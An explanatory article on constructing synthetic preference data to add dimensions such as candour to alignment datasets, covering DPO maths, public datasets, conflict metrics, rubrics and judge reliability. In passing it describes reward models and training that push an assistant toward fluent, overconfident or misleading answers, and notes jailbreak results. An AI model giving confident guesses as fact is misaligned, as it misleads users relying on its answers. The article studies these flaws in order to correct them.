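# Constructing synthetic preference data to add new alignment dimensions to existing datasets

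## Preference pairs, alignment dimensions and why datasets leave some out

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons that developers use to shape how a pretrained language model answers. Each entry is a *preference pair*: a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one as preferred (chosen) and the other as rejected. An *alignment dimension* is one quality on which labellers compare responses, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or candour about uncertainty. Most public datasets cover only a few dimensions, and training on them does not reliably teach a model about the others.

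Developers can add a quality that a dataset lacks by paying people for new comparisons or by building *synthetic preference data*, meaning pairs whose responses, labels or both come from a model or a program. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example, Anthropic researchers started with assistants trained only for helpfulness and used feedback from a language model to add harmlessness.

In an invented example, a bicycle shop runs a chat assistant. A customer writes that his brake pads look thin and asks whether he can still ride 60 kilometres on Sunday. One response says yes, because pads last well over a thousand kilometres. The other says it depends on how much pad is left, which the assistant cannot see, and explains how to measure it. The shop asks its labellers which response is more helpful, and they pick the confident one because it settles the question.

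### How a pair becomes a training signal

The usual mathematics comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that labellers prefer the higher-scoring response more often the larger its lead:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

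The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal and about 73 per cent when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1.

Nobody observes the hidden reward, so developers estimate it. A *reward model* $r_\phi$ is a model, often a language model with an extra output layer, that gives each response a single number; $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Developers fit it by minimising

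$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser) and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then tune the language model towards responses with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

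Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, keeps the goal of RLHF, which is high reward minus a penalty for distance from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. That problem has an exact solution, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the best possible model $\pi^*$:

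$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ is awkward to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels as soon as the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What is left is a loss on the language model itself. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\rho_\theta$ for the log-ratio, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response:

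$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response, multiplied by $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

For the bicycle pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the model and its reference are identical before training, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted preference is $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. If some training changes the log-ratio to +2 for the confident answer, which the labellers chose, and to −1 for the cautious one, the confident answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before and the cautious answer about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2-(-1)) = 0.3$, the predicted preference is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$ and the loss is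 $-\ln 0.574 = 0.554$.

Because $\beta$ is so small, the log-ratios must move far apart before the model fits the label closely. A predicted preference of 90 per cent needs a margin of about 2.2, which requires a gap of 22 between the log-ratios, compared with 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. Each pair's update also shrinks as the model learns that pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that the loss weights each update by the probability the model gives to the wrong ordering, which here has fallen from 0.5 to 0.426.

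By this measure training is going well, even though the shop's assistant is becoming more likely to guess about brakes. The formula takes into account which response won but not why. If the labellers had judged candour, the other response would have won, and the same two log-ratios would give a margin of −0.3 and a loss of 0.854, higher than before training began.

### Several qualities in one label

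The brake question produced a *conflicting pair*, in which one response is better on one dimension and worse on another. A single label can mark only one response as preferred, and training then pushes the model in the wrong direction on the dimension where that response is worse.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness and tested each on the other quality. The models did much worse than chance, which means that helpfulness labels tended to favor the more harmful response. When someone asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one. Reward models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data learned when to prioritize each quality.

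The reward models in the same work also scored some candid answers too low, for a related reason. They picked the better response in 86 per cent of test comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but made three errors with great confidence. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was fluent, thorough and misleading. In the worst case, the models favoured an answer about how American presidential elections work that gave the wrong number of electors. Bai and colleagues reasonably caution that people had written that answer, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models.

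Averaging scores can hide a conflict between dimensions even when the dataset records it. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, then averaged the four scores into one reward. Suppose the confident brake answer gets 5, 4, 2 and 5, and the cautious one gets 3, 4, 5 and 3. The confident answer wins, with an average of 4.0 against 3.75, despite scoring three points lower on honesty. Because the dataset keeps the separate scores, later users can find such pairs and treat them differently, which they couldn't do with only a chosen-or-rejected label.

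Scoring the aspects separately seems to help somewhat, even when the scores are then averaged. A reward model built on the averaged aspect scores agreed with human choices 71.0 per cent of the time across four test sets, against 69.9 per cent for one built on a single overall score. Most of that gap came from one test set. Cui and colleagues point out that GPT-4 saw four responses side by side when it scored the aspects but only one at a time when it gave overall scores, so the gain cannot be attributed to separate scoring alone.

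Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the loss on one dimension or skill that comes from training for another. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to follow stated preference scores, reports an example among its baselines. Ordinary DPO on mixed data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's harmlessness from 2.58 to 5.14 on a ten-point scale, but lowered its helpfulness from 6.53 to 5.99 and its honesty from 8.20 to 8.02. The size of the loss varies with the model. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their small models' scores on general language skills, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and did no worse on tests with them.

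When improving one dimension makes another worse, some of the loss may be unavoidable. The *Pareto front* helps identify that part. It is the set of outcomes in which no dimension can improve without another getting worse. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, approximate the front by training a series of models on a weighted sum of two rewards, $(1-w)\,r_1 + w\,r_2$, with $w$ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each model gives one point on a chart of harmlessness against helpfulness. A model below the front can still improve on both axes through better data or training, so a fall in helpfulness during safety training does not prove that the whole fall was necessary for safety. The front can also move. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, larger reward models were more accurate on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and their accuracy depended less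 on the proportions of the data.

### What four public datasets contain

Four datasets come up often in work on adding dimensions. Bai and colleagues built HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), and Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) and *HelpSteer2* (2024) each present a dataset of the same name.

| Dataset | Contents | Labellers | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
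| HH-RLHF | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness and harmlessness, in separate conversations |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Pairs with two separate preferences, and pairs with a single one | People | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts with four responses each, giving 340,025 pairs | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
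| HelpSteer2 | 10,679 prompts with two responses each | People | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and at one point about 20 people had produced some 80 per cent of the data. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response at each turn. The conversation then continued from that response, so it tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues came to think that this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to continue from the better response. They deliberately left out honesty as a separate dimension because they expected methods other than human feedback to work better for it. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and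 workers often preferred responses with dead web links.

PKU-SafeRLHF labels helpfulness and harm separately, so developers can train a model of each. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports that training with the separated labels produced markedly safer models than training with single labels. However, the experiment also changed the training method. It used the single labels with ordinary RLHF and the separated labels with Safe RLHF, which adds a second model to estimate harm. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the labels.

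The count of prompts in HelpSteer2 comes from *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which reuses the dataset to test whether models can produce responses with different mixes of its attributes. The dataset's written criteria show how even a carefully built dataset can leave out a dimension. The top helpfulness score, 4 on a scale of 0 to 4, goes to a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Read literally, that rewards a thorough answer to a dangerous request. The top correctness score requires a response to contain nothing false and omit no necessary detail, so a response that admits to not knowing something would lose points for the missing detail.

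Human labels are too noisy to be a clean standard for judging UltraFeedback's machine labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63 per cent of HH-RLHF comparisons. In a check by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with individual student annotators on 59.7 per cent of pairs, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the second check allowed ties, so random agreement would be 33 per cent.

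UltraFeedback is the clearest example of a dataset with a gap. Its prompts come from six existing collections, chosen with the four scored abilities in mind, and the paper states that it intentionally adds no safety-oriented conversations. It warns that models trained on the data may still produce toxic or unethical text under adversarial prompting. Ordinary tests showed little sign of this problem, and on a general set of instructions the paper's own model scored above OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in the toxicity and ethics categories.

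The results were different when Guo and colleagues tested several open models on jailbreaks, which are harder prompts written to trick a model out of its restrictions. Zephyr-7B-beta, whose developers had run DPO on UltraFeedback, scored 7.27 out of 10 for helpfulness and 2.63 for harmlessness. Guo and colleagues offer the scores of such outside models for reference only, because the models differ in training and data, so the low harmlessness score is not evidence that UltraFeedback made the model less safe. It fits the simpler explanation that UltraFeedback had nothing to offer on safety. Guo and colleagues, who include several of UltraFeedback's makers, name the absence of safety data as one reason for building a supplement, UltraSafety.

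### The order of the work

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, divides making alignment data into three stages. These stages are also a sensible order to follow when adding a dimension.

*Response synthesis* produces the candidate responses to each prompt. They can come from a stronger model or an existing dataset, which takes less compute but trains the model on text it would seldom generate. They can also be on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generates them. On-policy responses are closer to the model's usual output, but they require more compute and may make training unstable if the model is weak.

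In *preference evaluation*, people or a *judge* then evaluate the candidates. A judge is a model that scores responses against written criteria (a *rubric*). At this stage, the developers also decide whether to keep a separate score for each dimension or only a total.

*Preference instantiation* turns the judgments into the form the training method uses: a single score for each response, a chosen and a rejected response for DPO, or a ranked group.

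For the bicycle shop, this means generating several answers to the brake question, having a judge score each for candour, and pairing a high scorer with a low one. Mistakes early in this sequence are hard to repair later. If every answer is equally overconfident, even the best judge will find no difference to reward, and if the judge returns only a total score, no method of pairing can recover the candour score. Song runs no experiments and bases these principles on a reading of earlier methods, but the reasoning is hard to fault. In iterative training the sequence becomes a loop, because each round changes the answers the model generates for the judge to score in the next.

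The prompts are chosen before all three stages. Song's formal description starts with prompts drawn from a given distribution and then covers the responses. UltraFeedback used 17 models to write responses and a detailed rubric for each of its four aspects, but its makers left dangerous requests out of the prompts, so neither the models nor the rubrics could add examples of how to handle them.

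## Auditing the dataset and defining the new dimension

Before generating any data, developers should check how the responses in their existing pairs differ on the new quality. If they hardly differ, the developers need new responses. If they differ but nobody has compared them on that quality, new labels for the old pairs may be enough. New data would mostly repeat the old if the response that wins on an existing dimension nearly always wins on the new quality too.

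Suppose the bicycle shop has a dataset labelled only for helpfulness and wants to add labels for candour about uncertainty. One customer asks how many kilometres a commuter bike's chain will last, and the shop has three responses.

| Response | Text | Helpfulness | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It will last 5,000 kilometres, so don't think about it until then. | 4 | 1 |
| B | That depends on rain, dirt and how often you clean it, and I can't see any of those. | 3 | 5 |
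| C | Probably 3,000 to 5,000 kilometres. I'm fairly sure of the range but not of where your bike falls in it. A chain-wear gauge will tell you when to replace it. | 5 | 5 |

A is confident and unsupported, while B is hedged and thin. C gives a best estimate, its confidence and a way to check.

With labels for helpfulness alone, C is preferred to A, which also teaches candour, and A is preferred to B, which teaches the model to guess. C is also preferred to B, but that pair contains no information about candour because their candour scores are equal. One pair in three therefore trains against candour, yet the correlation between helpfulness and candour across the three responses is exactly zero. A developer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the two dimensions don't interfere, so an audit also has to count the pairs in which they conflict.

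### Scoring a sample of pairs

An easy first step is to look at what the existing labels reward. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method that derives written principles from preference labels, so that people can inspect them for unintended biases. If the shop's labels produced a principle such as "prefer the answer that settles the question", that would be an early warning. The method is less useful for proving that a quality is absent from the responses, because a quality can vary widely between responses but rarely determine which one is preferred.

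The main step is to have a judge score both responses in a random sample of pairs on the old dimension and the new one. A short definition of the new dimension is enough for a first pass. For each pair, the developers subtract the rejected response's scores from the chosen response's scores, then count these differences and correlate them across the two dimensions. Differences are more informative than raw scores because reward models and DPO learn only from the contrast within a pair. Raw scores on the two dimensions can also be correlated simply because some prompts are easier than others.

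Say the shop samples 400 pairs and finds a candour gap of two points or more in 60 of them. A model could learn little about candour from the other 85 per cent. In 42 of the 60, or 70 per cent, the chosen response is the less candid one. The margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the shop can be fairly sure that its data favours overconfidence, but not by how much.

| Result in the sample | Likely state of the dimension | Next step |
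|---|---|---|
| Few pairs differ on candour | Missing | Generate new responses, and probably new prompts |
| Many differ, and the chosen response is the more candid about half the time | Present but unlabelled | Relabel existing pairs |
| Many differ, and the chosen response is nearly always the more candid | Carried by helpfulness | Look for pairs in which the two come apart |
| Many differ, and the chosen response is usually the less candid | Present and in conflict | Relabel, and handle the conflicting pairs separately |

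A strong correlation can also come from the judge. In a *halo effect*, a rater's overall impression of a response influences every separate score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for this in essay scores from 12 model judges. After fitting a rating model, it found that the unexplained parts of the judges' scores for different traits still correlated at 0.264 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The raw correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, but they mostly reflected real links between the traits. A raw correlation of 0.6 between helpfulness and candour therefore wouldn't prove that there was a halo effect or that the two dimensions overlapped. Responses like B are a better test, because if the judge gives B a low candour score for being unhelpful, the problem is in the judge or its instructions.

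### Measuring conflict with Hummer's metric

Counting pairs shows how often two dimensions disagree, but not how much damage the disagreement does in training. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, propose a direct measure called *Alignment Dimension Conflict* (ADC). They divide a dataset into one part for each of its $n$ dimensions, train a reward model on all of it, and record the model's accuracy $u_s$ on each dimension $s$. They then make $n$ copies, train copy $i$ further on dimension $i$ alone, and record its new accuracy $\bar u_{i,s}$ on every other dimension:

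$$\text{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\;0\}\big)^2$$

The minimum sets every gain to zero, so only losses count, and squaring gives large losses extra weight. Suppose extra training on helpfulness lowers the shop's accuracy on candour by 10 points, and extra training on candour lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 4 points. The ADC is then $(100+16)/2 = 58$. If the second change had been a gain, the ADC would be 50.

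Wu and colleagues used the metric to test Hummer, a dataset they built from UltraFeedback to have little conflict. The construction had three stages:

1. GPT-4 read 400 randomly chosen pairs. For each pair it named the better response, the quality that made it better and the reason. This produced 37 qualities.
2. GPT-4 merged overlapping qualities and kept the most independent ones. Six remained in the final dataset: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity.
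3. GPT-4 scored both responses in every pair from 0 to 5 on each dimension, and the researchers filed the pair under the dimension with the largest gap. By this rule, C against A would go under candour, where the gap is 4 points, and not under helpfulness, where it is 1.

In an earlier version of the third stage, GPT-4 chose from a list of all the definitions, but it tended to choose whichever came first. Scoring one dimension at a time avoided this problem and is worth copying. For 11.2 per cent of the pairs, two or more dimensions had nearly equal gaps. Wu and colleagues assigned these pairs at random in Hummer and removed them from a stricter version, Hummer-F, which also excludes pairs with a gap below 0.5.

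They trained reward models on each dataset from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For Hummer, they also tried *hybrid sampling*, which draws more training pairs from dimensions with below-average accuracy. The last column of the table gives scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

| Dataset | Dimensions | Sampling | ADC (lower is better) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
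| HH-RLHF | 2 | Ordinary | 85.04 | 56.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | Ordinary | 67.23 | 68.34 |
| Hummer | 6 | Ordinary | 14.35 | 68.55 |
| Hummer | 6 | Hybrid | 11.04 | 71.52 |
| Hummer-F | 6 | Ordinary | 12.92 | 70.39 |
| Hummer-F | 6 | Hybrid | 9.62 | 72.13 |

Wu and colleagues describe the older datasets' conflict as 8 to 10 times as high as Hummer's, but their figures give ratios between about 4.7 and 8.8. ADC also exaggerates the difference because it squares losses. UltraFeedback's ADC is six times that of Hummer with hybrid sampling, which corresponds to losses about two and a half times as large. On RewardBench, Hummer with ordinary sampling barely beats UltraFeedback, so most of Hummer's gain with hybrid sampling came from the sampling method.

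Hummer's method of achieving low conflict is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to copy it. GPT-4 chose the dimensions partly for their independence, and neither harmlessness nor honesty is among the final six. The researchers had also removed UltraFeedback pairs whose total scores were too close, using a threshold of 4 points, which cut about 100,000 pairs to 46,000. Such a filter removes many conflicting pairs. In the brake-pad example, the confident answer's scores total 16 and the cautious answer's total 15, so the filter would have removed the pair. A developer who wants to add candour can't discard such pairs, because the model has to learn what to do in those cases. ADC is more useful for comparing one dataset before and after a change than for ranking datasets whose dimensions differ in number and kind.

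ADC also covers only the dimensions a dataset already has. Wu and colleagues tested how often their reward models preferred a jailbroken response to a safe one. Further training on instruction-following raised that rate by 8.5 percentage points for the UltraFeedback model, but ADC could not measure this loss because UltraFeedback has no harmlessness dimension. The largest rise for the Hummer model with hybrid sampling was 3.6 points, after further training on accuracy. A second version of the metric, ADC-B, measures losses on RewardBench's categories instead, which should catch some of these side effects.

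### Dimensions that differ mainly in name

ADC counts only losses, so it would show no conflict between two copies of the same dimension under different names, because training on one would improve the other. Overlap therefore needs its own test, and Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. In their main experiments, they separated the preferences that users share from those of individuals and found no reliable benefit from modelling the individuals. This required a set of distinct concepts, and an appendix reports how much their first set overlapped.

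The set had eleven concepts, including helpfulness, factuality, safety, values and confidence. A language model wrote pairs of responses for each concept, meant to differ in that concept alone. A reward model converted each response into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the average difference between the embeddings of the high and low versions was used as the concept's direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

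To count how many distinct directions the set contained, Eldagla and colleagues computed its *effective rank*, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values. With $s_k$ for the singular values, which measure how far the directions spread along each independent axis, the usual form is:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The eleven concept directions had an effective rank of 3.48. Identical directions would have a rank of 1, and perpendicular directions of equal length a rank of 11. Five concepts related to general quality had an effective rank of only 1.54, and the safety and values directions had a cosine of 0.98 (about 11 degrees apart). Eldagla and colleagues kept one of the quality concepts, dropped the others and added six stylistic concepts, but the resulting twelve still had an effective rank of only 5.19.

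This is a reason for the shop to check that "candour", "honesty" and "calibration" differ before adding them as three dimensions. If they overlap heavily, three labels could provide little more information than one. Averaging all the shop's scores would then count the same quality three times and unintentionally reduce the weight of helpfulness.

The cosine of 0.98 still doesn't prove that safety and values are the same thing, because it comes from one reward model and one set of generated texts, and the result can depend a lot on the texts. When Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples for six concepts from identical prompts, the two versions of a concept had an average cosine of only 0.667, and for repetition the cosine was negative. Examples of two concepts written by one model can therefore look more alike than examples of one concept written by two models, perhaps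 because a model uses the same generic contrast between good and bad answers for both concepts.

When two dimensions have a high cosine, it is sensible to look for responses that separate them, as A and B do for helpfulness and candour. If neither people nor models can produce a convincing response that scores high on one dimension and low on the other, the developers should merge the two. Psychologists call evidence that two measures capture different things *discriminant validity*. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) tests its six dimensions of reasoning for this and finds that they fall into two groups, with fairly strong correlations among the measures that depend on the final answer.

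### Writing a rubric that two judges apply alike

After choosing a dimension, the developers need a rubric precise enough for two judges to reach the same score separately. The shop might define candour as how closely the confidence a response conveys matches the support for its claims.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every claim is as firm as its support allows, and the response identifies anything important that it cannot know |
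| 4 | The main answer meets that standard, but a minor claim is too firm or too weak |
| 3 | The response expresses doubt in general terms without saying which claim is doubtful |
| 2 | The main answer is too firm, with only a token hedge |
| 1 | The response presents a guess as a fact |

Judges can interpret the score descriptions differently, so the rubric also needs rules for predictable hard cases. Judges should not lower the candour score because a response is short or unhelpful. Without that rule, one judge might give B a 5 for admitting what it cannot see, while another might give it a 2 for being useless. For a question with a settled answer, a plain statement scores 5 and invented doubt scores at most 3, so that judges don't reward unnecessary hedging. Scored examples such as A, B and C also help. The same rubric can later guide the model that writes new responses.

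Detailed criteria seem to make judges more consistent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that they substantially reduced the variation in judges' scores in a small follow-up test on one set of dialogues. No model in the paper's main experiment was acceptably consistent on every criterion, so a judge that works well for helpfulness still needs a separate check for candour.

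Developers should also use the candour score rather than an overall verdict from the same judge. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how well judges' scores on individual criteria explain their overall verdicts. The share of variance explained ranged from 74 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 10 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, whose verdicts mostly depended on something outside the rubric.

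### Checking the judges

Raw agreement can flatter a pair of judges. Suppose two judges sort 100 responses into candid and not candid, and each calls 80 of them candid. They agree on 70 candid responses and 10 others, so their raw agreement is 80 per cent. But two judges who picked 80 responses at random would agree 68 per cent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68} = 0.375$$

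Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On a five-point scale, a weighted version treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* extends this approach to more than two judges.

Two judges can correlate perfectly without ever agreeing, as when one always scores a point below the other. This offset hardly matters when the same judge scores both responses in a pair, because it cancels, but it matters if the shop keeps only responses with a candour score of at least 4. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, advises interpreting correlation and agreement separately. In the 13 studies it examined, correlations between judges and human experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

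Two model judges can agree and both be wrong. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, reports agreement separately for each dimension and also requires comparison with human experts. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently a set of scores moves together, can't replace that comparison. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that clustered errors can raise alpha, so the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate.

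The most worrying evidence about candour comes from *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), in which Chen, Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. The judges kept their verdict 94.5 per cent of the time when an edit changed only the formatting, word order or formality, but they changed their verdict only 31.9 per cent of the time when an edit made the claim overreach. A hedge is often what separates a candid answer from an overconfident one, yet removing one changed the verdict in just 21 per cent of cases. The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume so.

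The shop can run the same kind of test on its own judges. It would delete the words that express doubt from responses like C, which should lower the candour score. It would also reformat the original responses, which should not change the score. People need to confirm that each edit has the intended effect. Chen and colleagues had three annotators label every edit and decided in advance to exclude any type of edit with average agreement below 75 per cent. Overall agreement was 85.2 per cent, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for several raters) of 0.776, but agreement on edits that merely elaborated a sentence was 40.4 per cent.

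Part of that disagreement came from the text generator, which had added phrases such as "as is well known" that make an extra claim. After an automatic filter removed such phrases, the annotators still disagreed. One annotator thought a more precise description changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. The annotation guide had no rule for this. When judges or annotators repeatedly disagree about one kind of case, developers should look for a missing rule in the rubric before they replace the judge.

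## Choosing and rewriting the prompts

A rubric only helps when the responses differ, and the prompt limits how much they can differ. Suppose a customer asks the bicycle shop's assistant when the shop closes on Saturday, and the assistant has the opening hours. Nearly every response will give the right time and earn the same candour score. Sampling a hundred more would teach the model nothing about candour, so developers should settle the prompts before they generate responses.

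Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a measurement in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. They sample several responses to a prompt and use a reward model to predict, for every pair, the probability that one beats the other. The *preference variance* is the average squared distance of these probabilities from 0.5. It is 0 when all responses have the same reward, and it can't exceed 0.25. If two responses have rewards that differ by 2, the higher-reward response has a 0.88 predicted probability of winning, and the variance is about 0.145.

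They also derive an upper limit on the size of the DPO update that a prompt $x$ can produce:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) \rVert \;\le\; C(x)\cdot \text{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

Here PVar is the preference variance, and $C(x)$ depends on $\beta$, the length of the responses and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. Intuitively, labels on near-ties can favour either response, so their updates tend to cancel. The limit is loose, because cutting the variance to an eighth only halves the limit. The theorem also uses the preferences implied by the model in training, which are all 50 per cent before DPO begins, although fixed labels clearly change the model at that point. A second version estimates the variance with a separate reward model and adds error terms, so the case for using preference variance in practice rests mostly on the experiments.

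High-variance prompts did better in those experiments, though often only slightly. Across two models and two datasets, training on the highest-variance half of the prompts beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness that corrects for response length. In another run, training on the 10 per cent of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3 per cent, against 32.5 per cent for the full set.

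The measure covers overall preference, so a prompt can have high variance because its responses differ in helpfulness, even if they are all equally overconfident. The shop should look at the spread of the candour scores instead.

### Reusing, collecting and rewriting

Reusing old prompts takes the least work, and it suits a dimension that is present in the data but unlabelled. The prompts need not match the intended use exactly. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) presents a method that learns preferences from private data but applies them to public prompts, because generating private prompts too would use up the privacy budget. The resulting pairs were still effective for training. But reuse also keeps the gaps in the original dataset, such as UltraFeedback's lack of dangerous requests.

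Collecting targeted prompts fills such gaps. Guo and colleagues built UltraSafety for their work on controllable preferences, partly because they considered the existing HH-RLHF data too simple. Developers can also have a model write the prompts. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from a written criterion and ask a model for user queries that the criterion might apply to. Their instructions are worth copying. A query should sound like a real request and must not state the criterion, but a response that ignores the criterion should be weak.

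They then test each prompt by having several models write 20 responses in total. A judge scores every response twice, once with the criterion in view and once without it. They keep a prompt only if at least two responses satisfy the criterion, at least two violate it, and the satisfying group does better on the blind scores by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. In an ablation that had already removed the filters on individual pairs, also removing this prompt filter lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 31.33 to 28.67. On a legal test the score fell only from 46.65 to 46.21, which could easily be noise, since each figure comes from a single training run.

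For candour, the condition on blind scores would remove conflicts, as Hummer's filter on total scores does. Suppose four candid responses to the brake-pad question get blind scores of 6, 7, 6 and 7, and four overconfident ones get 7, 8, 7 and 8. The candid group averages one point lower, or about 1.7 standard deviations, so the filter would discard the prompt. The shop should require both candid and overconfident responses, and use the blind scores only to flag conflicts.

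Testing prompts this way also costs money. For medical data, Wang and colleagues needed 5.38 million judge calls to get 2,000 pairs from 22,000 criteria, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900. They attribute the low yield mainly to the prompt filter.

Rewriting is a middle option between reusing existing prompts and collecting new ones. It keeps a prompt's subject but changes what a good response has to address. *PLURAL* (2026), for example, uses a language model to turn terse survey questions about values into questions that someone might actually ask an assistant. The rewritten prompts may share an artificial pattern, which the model being trained then learns to associate with the new behaviour.

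### MORA's diagnostic experiment

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for rewriting prompts. They argue that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in training because most prompts call for only one of them. Their method, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), combines a dangerous request with an ordinary one, so a good response has to refuse part of the message and answer the rest.

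In one experiment, 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt were sampled from a base model, using helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2 and safety prompts from SafeRLHF. A judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, labelled each response safe or unsafe. On the helpfulness prompts, the share of responses scoring 4 or 5 changed by less than 2 per cent between 16 and 64 samples. On the safety prompts, over 30 per cent of responses stayed at the lowest helpfulness score.

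Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt limits the reward, but these figures are weak evidence for that. Sampling more responses from the same model shouldn't change the share that are good, but it does raise the chance of finding a rare good one. If 2 per cent of the responses to a prompt are both safe and useful, the chance of getting at least one is 28 per cent with 16 samples and 73 per cent with 64.

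The scoring rules also partly explain the low scores on safety prompts. The judge's instructions forbid lowering a helpfulness score because the content is illegal or dangerous, so a plain refusal to explain how to make a bomb would get a 1, and a detailed recipe could get a 5.

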